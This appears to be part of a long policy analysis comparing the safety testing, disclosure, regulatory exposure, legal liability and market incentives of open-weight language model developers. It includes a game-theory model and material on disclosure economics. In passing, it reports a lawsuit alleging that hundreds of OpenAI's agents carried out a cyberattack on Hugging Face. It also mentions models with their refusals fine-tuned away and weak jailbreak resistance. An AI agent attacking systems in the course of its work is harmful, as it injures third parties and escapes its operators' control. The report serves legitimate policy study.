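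### What does signing the Code of Practice change?

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Both American developers have signed it, but none of the three Chinese ones appears on the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and prove its compliance in another way.

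Signatories with a systemic-risk model commit to examining four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. They report their results to the AI Office but have to publish summaries only so far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks, which leaves them a lot of discretion. So European regulators, like Chinese ones, may hold test results that the public can't read, though the European results would at least be about severe harm.

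DeepSeek hasn't signed, but its own risk policy of 3 December 2026 covers nearly the same four dangers, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

### Does DeepSeek's V4 card match the EU form?

The transparency chapter comes with the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which developers can fill in. Its tick boxes mark which items developers must give to downstream businesses without being asked, and which they must give to the AI Office or national authorities only on request. DeepSeek's eight-page card for V4 closely follows the items for businesses.

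| Item in the EU form | For downstream businesses? | In the V4 card? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, model name, release date, dependencies | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and model size | Yes (size as a range) | Yes (exact size) |
| Types and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Yes | Partly: text, with a context length of 1 million |
| Distribution channels and licence | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy and intended uses | Yes | Yes |
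| Means of integration, required hardware and software | Yes | Yes, mostly as references to other pages |
| EU release date, kinds of system the model suits | Yes | No |
| Sources and cleaning of training data | Yes | Partly |
| Amount of training data, training time | No | No |
| Computing and energy used | No | No |
| Safety tests | The form has no such item | No |

DeepSeek's card resembles the form in more than its headings. Under the form's instructions, developers write "N/A" if a model doesn't derive from an earlier one, and also for hardware and software if customers use the model through an API. The card has "N/A" in all these places. Several labels, such as "Technical means for model integration", are identical in both.

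The data section has a different origin. Its sentences about licensed data match ones that Stanford CRFM quotes from DeepSeek's earlier public documents, including the company's page on how its models work. DeepSeek seems to have filled in a European template with existing text, some of it probably written for Chinese disclosure rules.

The match largely explains why the card contains no safety results, since the form has no field for figures such as a jailbreak rate. Developers of systemic-risk models document their evaluations separately, so the form isn't meant to replace a safety report. But DeepSeek could have added a safety section to the card, and the form doesn't explain why the technical report lacks one too. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek promised in its December policy to state which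 risks it evaluated. Future cards should be different if it keeps that promise.

DeepSeek's reason for filling in the form is less clear, since the company didn't have to if V4 falls under the open-source exemption. It may have expected V4-Pro to cross the computing threshold, or European customers may have wanted the paperwork.

### How does the EU enforce this?

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* puts the start of enforcement at 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones. R1, Phi-4-reasoning, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 came out before August 2025, so their developers have until August 2027. OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, three days too late for the longer deadline, so it is subject to enforcement now, as are V4 and K3.

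The AI Office can demand documents and run its own tests on a model. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a model's risks, or to restrict or withdraw it, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since nobody can recall downloaded weights, the AI Office would have to act before release or rely on fines. Collecting a fine from a company with no European office could be slow.

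In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendments would mainly postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. They would keep the basic duties for general-purpose models and the systemic-risk threshold.

### What do California and New York require?

The American law that most directly affects safety reporting is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The count includes the developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law defines deployment as making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, so it applies to publishing weights as well as to opening an API.

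Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, including details such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliated companies, must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must publish summaries of those assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators.

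SB 53 covers severe harm, not ordinary offensive content. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

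Of all the rules here, this law comes closest to requiring developers to publish what OpenAI published about gpt-oss. But its threshold excludes nearly all the open models in this comparison. V4-Pro would have to be trained on about 340 trillion tokens of text to reach it. OpenAI must follow the law for its large closed models, but a new gpt-oss model of similar size would still not be covered.

Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law. It uses the same computing and revenue thresholds but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act will take effect on 1 January 2027.

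### Federal policy towards open weights

No general US federal law requires developers to test open models or publish the results. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House issued in July 2025, encourages open-weight models because they could become global standards in business and research. It lets developers decide whether to release a model. OpenAI released gpt-oss 13 days after the plan was issued.

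The federal government has also tried to weaken state rules. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override some of them. An executive order can't override a state law without Congress or the courts, and Congress doesn't appear to have passed such legislation, so SB 53 still stands.

Another executive order, from June 2026, calls for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. It disclaims any licensing requirement, according to an October 2026 Lawfare analysis. Early access would be more useful for an open model than for a closed one. But Moonshot would not have to take part, and developers would not have to publish what the government finds.

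### Do the rules predict the reports?

The table shows which duties apply to each developer's open models in December 2026. Its entries for computing thresholds are based on the estimates above.

| Developer | Chinese assessment and filing | EU duties for its open models | Signed the EU Code? | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None for gpt-oss | Copyright policy and training summary | Yes | Applies to its largest closed models, not gpt-oss |
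| Microsoft | None for Phi's weights | Same for Phi-4-reasoning, from August 2027 | Yes | Doesn't apply to Phi |
| DeepSeek | For its chatbot and API | Same for V4, plus systemic-risk duties if V4-Pro exceeds 10²⁵ | No | V4-Pro appears to be far below the threshold |
| Alibaba | For its public Qwen services | Same for Qwen3, from August 2027 | No | Qwen3 is below the threshold |
| Moonshot | For its Kimi app and API | Full documentation for K3, plus systemic-risk duties if it exceeds 10²⁵ | No | Unclear for K3 |

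Legal requirements are a weak explanation for how much OpenAI and Microsoft each reported in 2025. Both companies worked under the same rules, but only OpenAI published a worst-case study. It did so almost five months before SB 53 took effect, for a model that the law wouldn't have covered. OpenAI may have been preparing for laws it expected, but its own Preparedness Framework already required tests for severe risks.

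Safety reporting also differs among Chinese companies that run public services under the same Interim Measures. Moonshot published safety results for K2 unprompted, DeepSeek published them for R1 only when a journal reviewed its paper, and Alibaba published none for Qwen3.

Stricter law hasn't led to longer safety sections over time either. DeepSeek released V4 and Moonshot released K3 after the EU's duties had come into force and the Chinese standard had replaced the earlier technical document. At launch, neither company published the kind of safety results it had published for older models.

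The rules better predict what kind of safety work a Chinese company does. DeepSeek's tests and filter deal with harmful content, much as Chinese regulators would want, and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot published a dangerous-capability test with the models compared here. But Microsoft also tested Phi only for content safety, and no Chinese regulator had asked it to, so a company might choose such tests under any legal system.

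Chinese law alone doesn't seem to account for Qwen3's good behaviour, because R1 came from a company under the same law and resisted jailbreaks poorly. R1's poor resistance may be partly due to the standard, since a provider can meet the 90% mark with a bank of plain questions. Alibaba must have done more with Qwen3, for reasons the law doesn't explain.

An open-weight model trained with clearly more than 10²⁶ operations would be a stronger test than any of these. If its developer also had more than $500 million in revenue, California would require it to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. Leaving them out of its report would be a violation that the attorney general could pursue.

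## Do lawsuits, customers or reputation penalise light safety work?

Even where the law doesn't require safety work, a developer that does little of it could lose lawsuits, customers or its reputation. So far, these penalties have fallen mostly on companies that run chatbots and on Chinese developers, the latter for reasons other than how safely their models behave. Stability AI, an open-weight developer, is being sued over weak safeguards, but none of the five companies compared here appears to have faced such a suit.

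### What would a victim have to prove?

Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model, removes its refusals and uses it to break into a hospital's computers. The attacker may be unknown or have no money, so the hospital might sue the developer instead. In an American court, it would probably claim negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. It would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, that the developer breached that duty, and that the breach caused its injury. Each of these must be more likely true than not, according to an explainer in Lawfare.

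Most American courts accept that a company can be liable for carelessly enabling someone else's foreseeable crime. But they often exempt ordinary business. Car dealers, for example, don't have to check that their customers can legally drive. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale law professor Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack, and finds it implausible that the developer should be liable merely for releasing it. Ramakrishnan also rejects the opposite view, held by some in the industry, that developers of general-purpose models should never be liable for misuse.

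To prove a breach, the hospital would need to name a precaution that a careful developer would have taken, such as filtering the training data or testing the model's hacking ability. It could also argue that publishing the weights was itself careless. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss could hurt its competitors in such a case, because it shows that a company can simulate an attacker before release.

Causation is probably the hardest part. A company that offers a model through an API can record each user's requests. Tse and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models can't trace misuse back to its source, and a victim usually can't either. The hospital would have to prove which model the attacker used and that the missing precaution would have prevented the attack. The developer could answer that the attacker would have trained the refusals away or picked another open model.

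Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse reason to prefer the riskier form of release, because victims can prove less about it. Such cases can still succeed, since courts sometimes accept weaker evidence of causation when the defendant was clearly careless.

A victim who sues under product liability might not have to prove carelessness, because in some cases the law requires only proof that the product was defective. But product liability law covers products that a business sells or distributes commercially. Ramakrishnan thinks it arguably applies to a company that gives a model away to promote its other business, and almost certainly doesn't apply to one with no commercial motive. DeepSeek and Moonshot sell API access to the same models they give away, so they would find it hard to claim they had no commercial motive.

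### Do open licences and European law protect the developer?

DeepSeek's R1 and V4 and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning use the MIT licence, while OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen3 use Apache 2.0. Under both licences, users accept the model "as is", with no warranty, and agree that the developer isn't liable for damages. Apache 2.0 makes an exception where the law requires one, such as for deliberate or grossly negligent acts.

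These terms could defeat a claim by a business that built a product on the model, but they offer much less protection against a claim by the hospital, which never downloaded the model or agreed to them. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that giving software away has never brought general immunity, and compares the idea of such immunity to an old, discredited rule that charities couldn't be sued. Wu, in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, proposes an exemption for fully open-source, non-commercial AI, while accepting that openness may increase misuse. None of the five developers would clearly qualify, because they publish weights without the training data and all run commercial AI businesses.

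The EU's revised Product Liability Directive comes close to Wu's proposal. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost personal data without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Free and open-source software is exempt if the developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. Putting software on a public repository isn't commercial by itself, but charging for it is, as is taking users' personal data for most purposes.

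It is unclear how the exemption applies to a developer that gives away a model's weights but also sells access to the model. A court would have to decide whether weights released without their training code count as open-source software. If a company builds an exempt open model into a product it sells, an injured customer can claim against that company but not against the model's developer. Where the directive applies, a licence can't remove the injured person's rights.

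All of this is untested. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so it does not apply to gpt-oss, V4 or Kimi K3, which came out earlier.

### Whom have victims actually sued?

Most suits over harmful AI output are against companies that run the service. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in 2025, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Plaintiffs like these avoid several of the hospital's problems. The company has records of the conversations, which show which model was involved. It also had a direct relationship with the user and could have changed the model and its filters at any time.

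Companies are also being sued over agents that they ran themselves. In September 2026, a non-profit law group sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack on Hugging Face by hundreds of OpenAI's agents, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Two months later, four campaign groups filed a broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, asking a California court to order changes in the companies' conduct (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Of the five developers compared here, only OpenAI is a defendant. It published by far the most safety work on an open model, so these suits are not aimed at developers who publish little.

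Stability AI makes Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators with open weights. In July 2026, victims of AI-generated child sexual abuse images added Stability to a class action that had begun against Elon Musk's AI company. Lieff Cabraser, the plaintiffs' law firm, alleges that Stability trained early versions on a dataset known to contain child sexual abuse images. It also alleges that a later version with stronger restrictions was less popular, and that Stability then removed those restrictions from the next release to win users back.

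Stability denies this and told a reporter that it has "implemented robust safeguards", according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). The plaintiffs say an app on the perpetrator's phone relied on Stability's tools, so they still have to connect the company to an image it never saw. No court has yet ruled on whether they can.

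If the argument succeeds, it could also affect language-model developers. The plaintiffs claim not just that Stability did too little, but that it knew how to do more, because it had already done so, and stopped for commercial reasons. A developer that trained one model carefully and its successor carelessly would be open to the same charge. DeepSeek and Moonshot stopped publishing jailbreak results with their newer models, but outsiders don't know whether they also did less safety training.

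Stability also faces a copyright suit that EVOX brought against it, Hugging Face and two other firms over about 104,000 car photographs, as PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports. A photo agency can look for its own pictures in a training set, which is much easier than proving which model helped a hacker. For now, developers probably have more legal reason to worry about the source of their training data than about jailbreaks.

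### Can publishing a risk finding backfire?

A developer that publishes a bad test result gives future plaintiffs evidence they could use to show that it knew of the danger. They could cite OpenAI's biology scores for the fine-tuned gpt-oss, or DeepSeek's jailbreak results for R1. Microsoft's one sentence about a "minor regression" in Phi-4-reasoning would be far less useful to them.

Ramakrishnan recognises that liability can discourage testing. A record of tests can help plaintiffs prove causation, and it can show that the company knew of a risk, which might lead a jury to add punitive damages. In industries such as chemicals and cars, regulators can force companies to test anyway. AI developers face much less of that pressure, so Ramakrishnan thinks a purely self-interested one has more reason than most manufacturers not to look for risks. Ramakrishnan argues that no change in liability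 rules would fully solve this, and that the law should therefore require developers to investigate the risks of their models and let independent parties check the work.

The threat of adverse judgments and costly settlements can also push AI companies towards safer practices, as Ramakrishnan and two co-authors argued in an earlier Lawfare article. Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, relies on lawsuits more than Ramakrishnan now does, and would hold developers liable for some harms even if they had been careful. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that published tests can also help a defendant. In *Raine*, OpenAI claims as part of its defence that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, and it refers to its published safety scores, which a company that had tested nothing couldn't do.

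Legal risk gives a developer more reason to avoid testing than to avoid publishing. In an American lawsuit, the plaintiff can usually demand the defendant's internal documents, so a bad result may come out even if the company kept it private. Publishing a result therefore adds only a little legal risk, and the developer can avoid creating the evidence only by not testing. This may explain why a company would skip a worst-case study, but it explains less well why DeepSeek would keep its completed evaluation of severe risks private, especially since American plaintiffs would struggle to get documents or damages from a company in Hangzhou.

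### Do businesses reject open models on safety grounds?

There is little public evidence that lawsuits, customers or reputation penalise light safety work. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for customer service because it was good, fast and cheap. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, had published no safety results for Qwen3. A company that rejects a model over safety has no reason to announce it, so the public record probably understates how often this happens. But Microsoft's safer version of R1 had very few users, which suggests that demand for safer models isn't large.

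Users seem to have penalised Stability AI for releasing a safer model. When the company filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2 in 2022, some users complained of censorship. Michigan Public reports that academic researchers later found this version much less popular than the ones before and after it. The filter may not have been the main reason, because version 2 was also worse at imitating artists' styles. The case also may not apply to reasoning models such as Qwen, because fewer people download Qwen to ask about nerve agents than use image generators to make sexual images.

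Cloud providers are the customers with the most influence, and they check models. When Microsoft added R1 to its Azure cloud in January 2025, it said it had red-teamed the model and evaluated its safety. A few months later its president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate that Microsoft employees weren't allowed to use DeepSeek's app because of where it stores data and the risk of Chinese propaganda. Microsoft objected to DeepSeek's service but was willing to sell the model once it could run it on its own servers.

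Developers don't seem to have lost much business because of these checks. Microsoft, Google and Amazon were reportedly negotiating with Moonshot over Kimi two months after the critical British and American assessment of K3.

### When the host supplies the safeguards

Cloud providers can accept a weakly protected model because they can add protection themselves. Azure puts a content filter around many of the open models it hosts by default. Amazon recommends its own filter, Guardrails, for the DeepSeek models on its Bedrock service. A bank that rents DeepSeek's R1 with such a filter gets a much safer system than the bare model.

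This weakens the developer's incentive. The bank judges the whole system, and the cloud provider pays for the filter. If R1 itself refused more harmful requests, the bank might hardly notice, and DeepSeek would earn nothing extra. The blog post *Responsibility follows control* describes how open weights divide control among the developer, the host, whoever fine-tunes the model and the company that builds a product on it. Each of them can reasonably expect another to deal with safety.

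Some hosts add no safeguards. The independent audit of Kimi K3, for example, tested the official weights on another company's servers with no filter. People who run a model on their own machines usually have no host to protect them, so they depend most on the safety training that the cloud market doesn't reward.

A cloud host could instead encourage safety work by refusing to list any model without a published safety report, or by paying more for models that need less filtering. No large cloud provider is known to do either.

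### What have governments penalised DeepSeek for?

DeepSeek has faced more official bans than the other four developers, nearly all over data and national security. Italy's privacy regulator blocked the chatbot in January 2025 because DeepSeek hadn't properly explained what it did with personal data. Taiwan and Australia soon barred the service from government systems over security risks. South Korea stopped new downloads of the app in February and allowed them again in April, after DeepSeek changed how it handled personal data.

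The US government went further in 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order is dated July, but the government didn't publish it until October. It exempts national security systems, and agencies can ask for exceptions. EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026) reports that the stated reason was the risk to sensitive information.

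The order also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which probably includes American software built on R1's open weights, even though a copy of R1 on an agency's own computers doesn't need to send anything to China. DeepSeek could not have avoided any of this by training its models to refuse more harmful requests.

These governments got changes on the issues they raised. South Korea obtained better privacy practices. Italy's competition authority opened a case in June 2025 because DeepSeek didn't clearly warn users that its chatbot can invent facts, and closed it in January 2026 after the company promised better warnings. DeepSeek's model card for V4 fits this pattern because it covers personal data in some detail but has no jailbreak results, although the EU's documentation form also explains much of that. Official pressure can apparently change what DeepSeek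 tells the public, but few officials have asked about jailbreaks or dangerous capabilities.

### Did critical evaluations change anything?

In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models complied with malicious requests far more often than American models did when testers used a common jailbreak. Seven months later, DeepSeek released V4 with no safety results. Moonshot went ahead and released K3's weights a few days after officials criticised its safeguards.

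Neither company seems to have lost many users. DeepSeek's annualised revenue passed $1 billion a year after CAISI's report, although it might have grown faster without the criticism. Chinese experts quoted in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) predict that the federal ban won't curb the global reach of Chinese models either. The article appeared in state media, so the prediction isn't neutral, but revenue so far is consistent with it.

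DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 is the best sign that outside pressure might be working. It came about six weeks after the US government published its ban. But it also came four months after the EU gained the power to enforce its rules on AI models, and two years after DeepSeek made safety promises to a Chinese industry group, so the ban may have had little influence on it.

### What did the copying allegations cost?

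In 2026, American companies and officials accused all three Chinese developers of training their models on answers from Anthropic's Claude without permission. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February. It alleged that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Rowe, 2026, *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*). In June, it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot over Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

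*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to hold China back and said the whole industry uses distillation. His defence doesn't address the charge about fake accounts.

The penalties came slowly and depended partly on diplomacy. An American government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell them, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). In October, Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported China's objections to the federal ban and to recent American sanctions over alleged theft of trade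 secrets. The US Commerce Department issued another rule in November, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes a wider effort to cut Chinese developers off from American chips and models.

These measures could hurt the companies badly, but a better safety record wouldn't protect them. The allegations may also discourage safety reporting. Microsoft could openly write that OpenAI's o3-mini had answered the safety requests it used to train Phi, but a company accused of copying Claude has good reason not to say where its refusal examples came from.

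Anthropic has also made Claude harder to copy. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes new restrictions that stop users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. If Chinese models learned some of their refusals from Claude, their developers may now have to do more of the refusal training themselves.

### What did the companies promise voluntarily?

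At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few more joined later. OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not. Each company promised to publish a framework by February 2025 that defined the level at which severe risks would be intolerable. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level.

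In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments organised by an industry alliance with close ties to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models and be more open about what the models can and can't do. The two lists overlap a good deal, but the Chinese one has no deadline for a public framework and no promise to hold back a dangerous model.

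OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework and applied it to gpt-oss. Microsoft published a framework on time, but it covers only the company's most advanced models. That helps explain how Microsoft could release Phi-4-reasoning two months later without testing it for dangerous capabilities and still keep its promise.

DeepSeek released R1 with a few sentences on safety, a month after it signed the Chinese commitments. Alibaba published Qwen3 about four months later with no safety results. Both may have kept their promise to red-team by doing it privately, but it is harder to argue that they kept their promise to be open.

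Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed both sets of commitments. It doesn't appear to have met the Seoul deadline, and the framework it wrote with Concordia AI came out only in November 2026. No one enforces either agreement, so it wasn't fined for being late. A company that breaks its commitments risks only criticism, which has more effect when its customers and investors are paying attention.

### Why a seller of closed models has more to lose

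OpenAI earns money from people who trust ChatGPT with their work and private questions. If someone used gpt-oss in a serious attack, newspapers would name OpenAI, and some of those customers might leave even though ChatGPT wasn't involved. OpenAI would also have to defend itself in American courts, where it already faces several suits and has assets that a victim could collect. It can't fix or withdraw the open model after release, so it has good reason to do the safety work beforehand.

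Developers known mainly for open models have less to lose from light safety work, because many of their users never pay them. These users chose a model for its price or capability and can run it without any continuing relationship with the company. DeepSeek and Moonshot will have more to lose as they earn more from their APIs, though their paying customers don't seem to have demanded safety reports so far.

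This explanation fits OpenAI well and Microsoft badly. Microsoft has an even larger business to protect but published one page on the safety of Phi-4-reasoning. Alibaba also sells closed models and runs a large cloud business, but published no safety results for Qwen3. Public attention may account for some of the difference. Journalists had waited months for OpenAI's open model and would have covered any failure closely, while Phi-4-reasoning was a small research model that few people outside the field had heard of. Even a company with a lot to lose has little reason to spend heavily on a model's safety if it expects nobody to notice a failure.

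## Is light safety investment a stable equilibrium?

A developer's reasons to spend on safety depend partly on what its competitors do. OpenAI lost some of gpt-oss's lead while it ran extra safety tests, and it would have lost less if its competitors had also stopped to test. In game theory, light investment is an equilibrium if no developer would gain by investing heavily while the others keep investing lightly.

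An agreement could get developers to do more safety work if they all want to but are afraid to go first, but not if they don't want to. They would publish the same thin model cards in either case, so it helps to work out which case describes open-weight developers.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two companies release open-weight models and compete for the same users. Each invests either heavily or lightly in safety. Investing heavily costs a company *c* in staff, computing and time, and brings it a private benefit *b*, such as customers' trust or a better defence in court. If only one company invests heavily, the other takes market share worth *d* from it, perhaps by releasing its model earlier.

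If both companies invest lightly in safety, each gets 0. If both invest heavily, each gets *b* − *c*. If one invests heavily and the other lightly, the heavy investor gets *b* − *c* − *d* and the light investor gets *d*.

Switching from light to heavy investment changes a company's payoff by *b* − *c* − *d*, whatever its rival does, so the company gains from switching only if *b* is greater than *c* + *d*. But if *b* is greater than *c*, the two companies would be better off with both investing heavily than with both investing lightly.

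The table uses *c* = 2 and *d* = 3. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity for any of the five developers. Each entry is the payoff to one company.

| Case | Both heavy | Heavy, rival light | Light, rival heavy | Both light | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 1 | −1 | −4 | 3 | 0 | Both light |
| *b* = 3 | 1 | −2 | 3 | 0 | Both light |
| *b* = 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Both heavy |
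| *b* = 3, with penalty *r* = 4 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | Both light or both heavy |

At *b* = 1 the companies are content to invest lightly in safety. Their payoffs don't include the harm to outsiders, such as a hospital whose computers someone attacks with the model.

At *b* = 3, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each is better off if both invest heavily (1) than if both invest lightly (0), but each does better by investing lightly whatever the other does. At *b* = 6, the benefit is large enough that each invests heavily even if its rival doesn't.

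The last row adds a penalty *r* for being the only light developer. Journalists might single that company out, or a cloud provider might drop its model because a safer one is available. The payoff from going light against a heavy rival is now 3 − 4 = −1, which is worse than the 1 from staying heavy, so it becomes stable for both companies to stay heavy. It is also still stable for both to stay light, because a company that switched to heavy alone would fall from 0 to −2.

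Because there are two stable outcomes, a company's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If it thinks its rival will invest heavily with probability *p*, it should invest heavily too when *p* is greater than (*c* + *d* − *b*)/*r*, which here is one half. Without the penalty, a company that plays only once does better by investing lightly, whatever *p* is.

### When the companies differ

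Real developers differ in *b* and *c*. Suppose a large seller of closed models has *b* = 6 and *c* = 2, because it has a valuable reputation to protect, and a start-up has *b* = 1 and *c* = 3, because safety work takes up more of its staff. If the large company invests heavily and the start-up invests lightly, the large company gets 1 and the start-up gets 3. Neither gains by switching, because the large company would drop to 0 and the start-up to −2.

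Uneven investment can therefore be an equilibrium, rather than a passing stage before every company rises to OpenAI's level or sinks to the lowest one. Even with a penalty of 4 for being the only light company, this start-up would still stay light, since it would get −1 by doing so.

A start-up with *b* = 3 and *c* = 2 would respond to the penalty by investing heavily. It knows that the large company will invest heavily regardless, so its own payoff is 1 if it does the same and −1 if it invests lightly. One committed developer can therefore lead others to invest heavily, but only if they are penalized for investing less. None of the other four has published a worst-case study like OpenAI's, which suggests that the penalty has been small so far.

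Careful safety training lowers benchmark scores only slightly, and refusals haven't visibly driven users away, so *d* may be small. But customers and courts have rarely rewarded safety work on open models, so *b* seems small as well. If *d* is close to zero, heavy investment is worthwhile whenever *b* is greater than *c*, and the dilemma almost disappears. A developer would then invest lightly because heavy investment isn't worthwhile, whatever its rivals do.

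That looks more like *b* = 1 than *b* = 3, at least for content-safety tests, which are cheap to run and can't lower a score. The dilemma is more plausible for worst-case studies, which delay a release by weeks.

### Why doesn't silence count as bad news?

Publishing is a separate choice from investing. Alibaba seems to have trained Qwen3 to refuse harmful requests fairly well but published no results. A company that does this gives up whatever part of *b* depends on other people knowing about the work.

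Economists have an argument that such silence shouldn't last. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may say nothing, but can't lie. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer assumes the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" must mean exactly six. The seller can't gain by being vague, so it tells the whole truth, even if it has no competitors.

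Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but not misstate them. The buyer's best response to missing information is "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

With several sellers, disclosure starts with the best and works down, a process economists call unravelling. Suppose five models resist 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of jailbreaks, and buyers value a silent developer's model at the average of the silent group. If all five developers are silent, that average is 50%, so the developer of the best model gains by publishing. The average of the rest is then 40%, so the developers at 70% and 50% publish. That lowers the average to 20%, so the developer at 30% publishes. Only the developer at 10% is still silent, and everyone knows its model is the worst.

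The published record looks nothing like this. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the conditions that unravelling requires, and the market for open models does not meet several of them.

Full disclosure depends on publishing having no downside. If publishing lowers a developer's payoff by the equivalent of 25 points in the example, the developers at 90 and 70 still publish, but the one at 50 stays silent because it would get 25 by publishing and 30, the silent group's average, by not publishing. Readers then can't tell its moderately good model from a terrible one. For a table of jailbreak scores, the downside is mostly embarrassment and legal risk, while a worst-case study is expensive to produce.

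Buyers also have to be able to check the claim. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's boast of being the best in the world. Microsoft's "minor regression" for Phi-4-reasoning is closer to the boast. Open weights should make checking easier, since anyone can download the model and attack it. But each developer picks its own questions and jailbreaks, so a 90% from one company may be weaker evidence of safety than a 70% from another. Buyers might expect every report to include a GPQA Diamond score, but there is no safety test they expect in the same way. A missing GPQA score would probably make people suspicious, so unravelling may be working quite well for capabilities.

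Above all, buyers have to notice when a developer is silent about safety and assume the worst. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player had private information and could disclose it or stay silent. These players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The players who withheld information correctly expected this. Someone who downloads a model for its coding score and never learns how it handles jailbreaks gets no such feedback.

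Sellers must also know the quality of their own products, and a developer that never tested its model has no results to withhold. Dranove and Jin cite research showing that a duty to disclose can reduce testing, because companies may look for fewer findings if they expect to have to publish them. They also discuss cigarette makers, who all kept quiet about long-term harm, even those with less harmful brands, because the news would have hurt demand for the whole industry. Open-weight developers may be in a similar position on malicious fine-tuning, since even the most careful would have to report that an attacker can remove its model's refusals.

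Dranove and Jin also mention the worry that a seller who publishes a good result today may feel obliged to publish a worse one later. DeepSeek and Moonshot do not seem to have felt this obligation when they launched V4 and K3.

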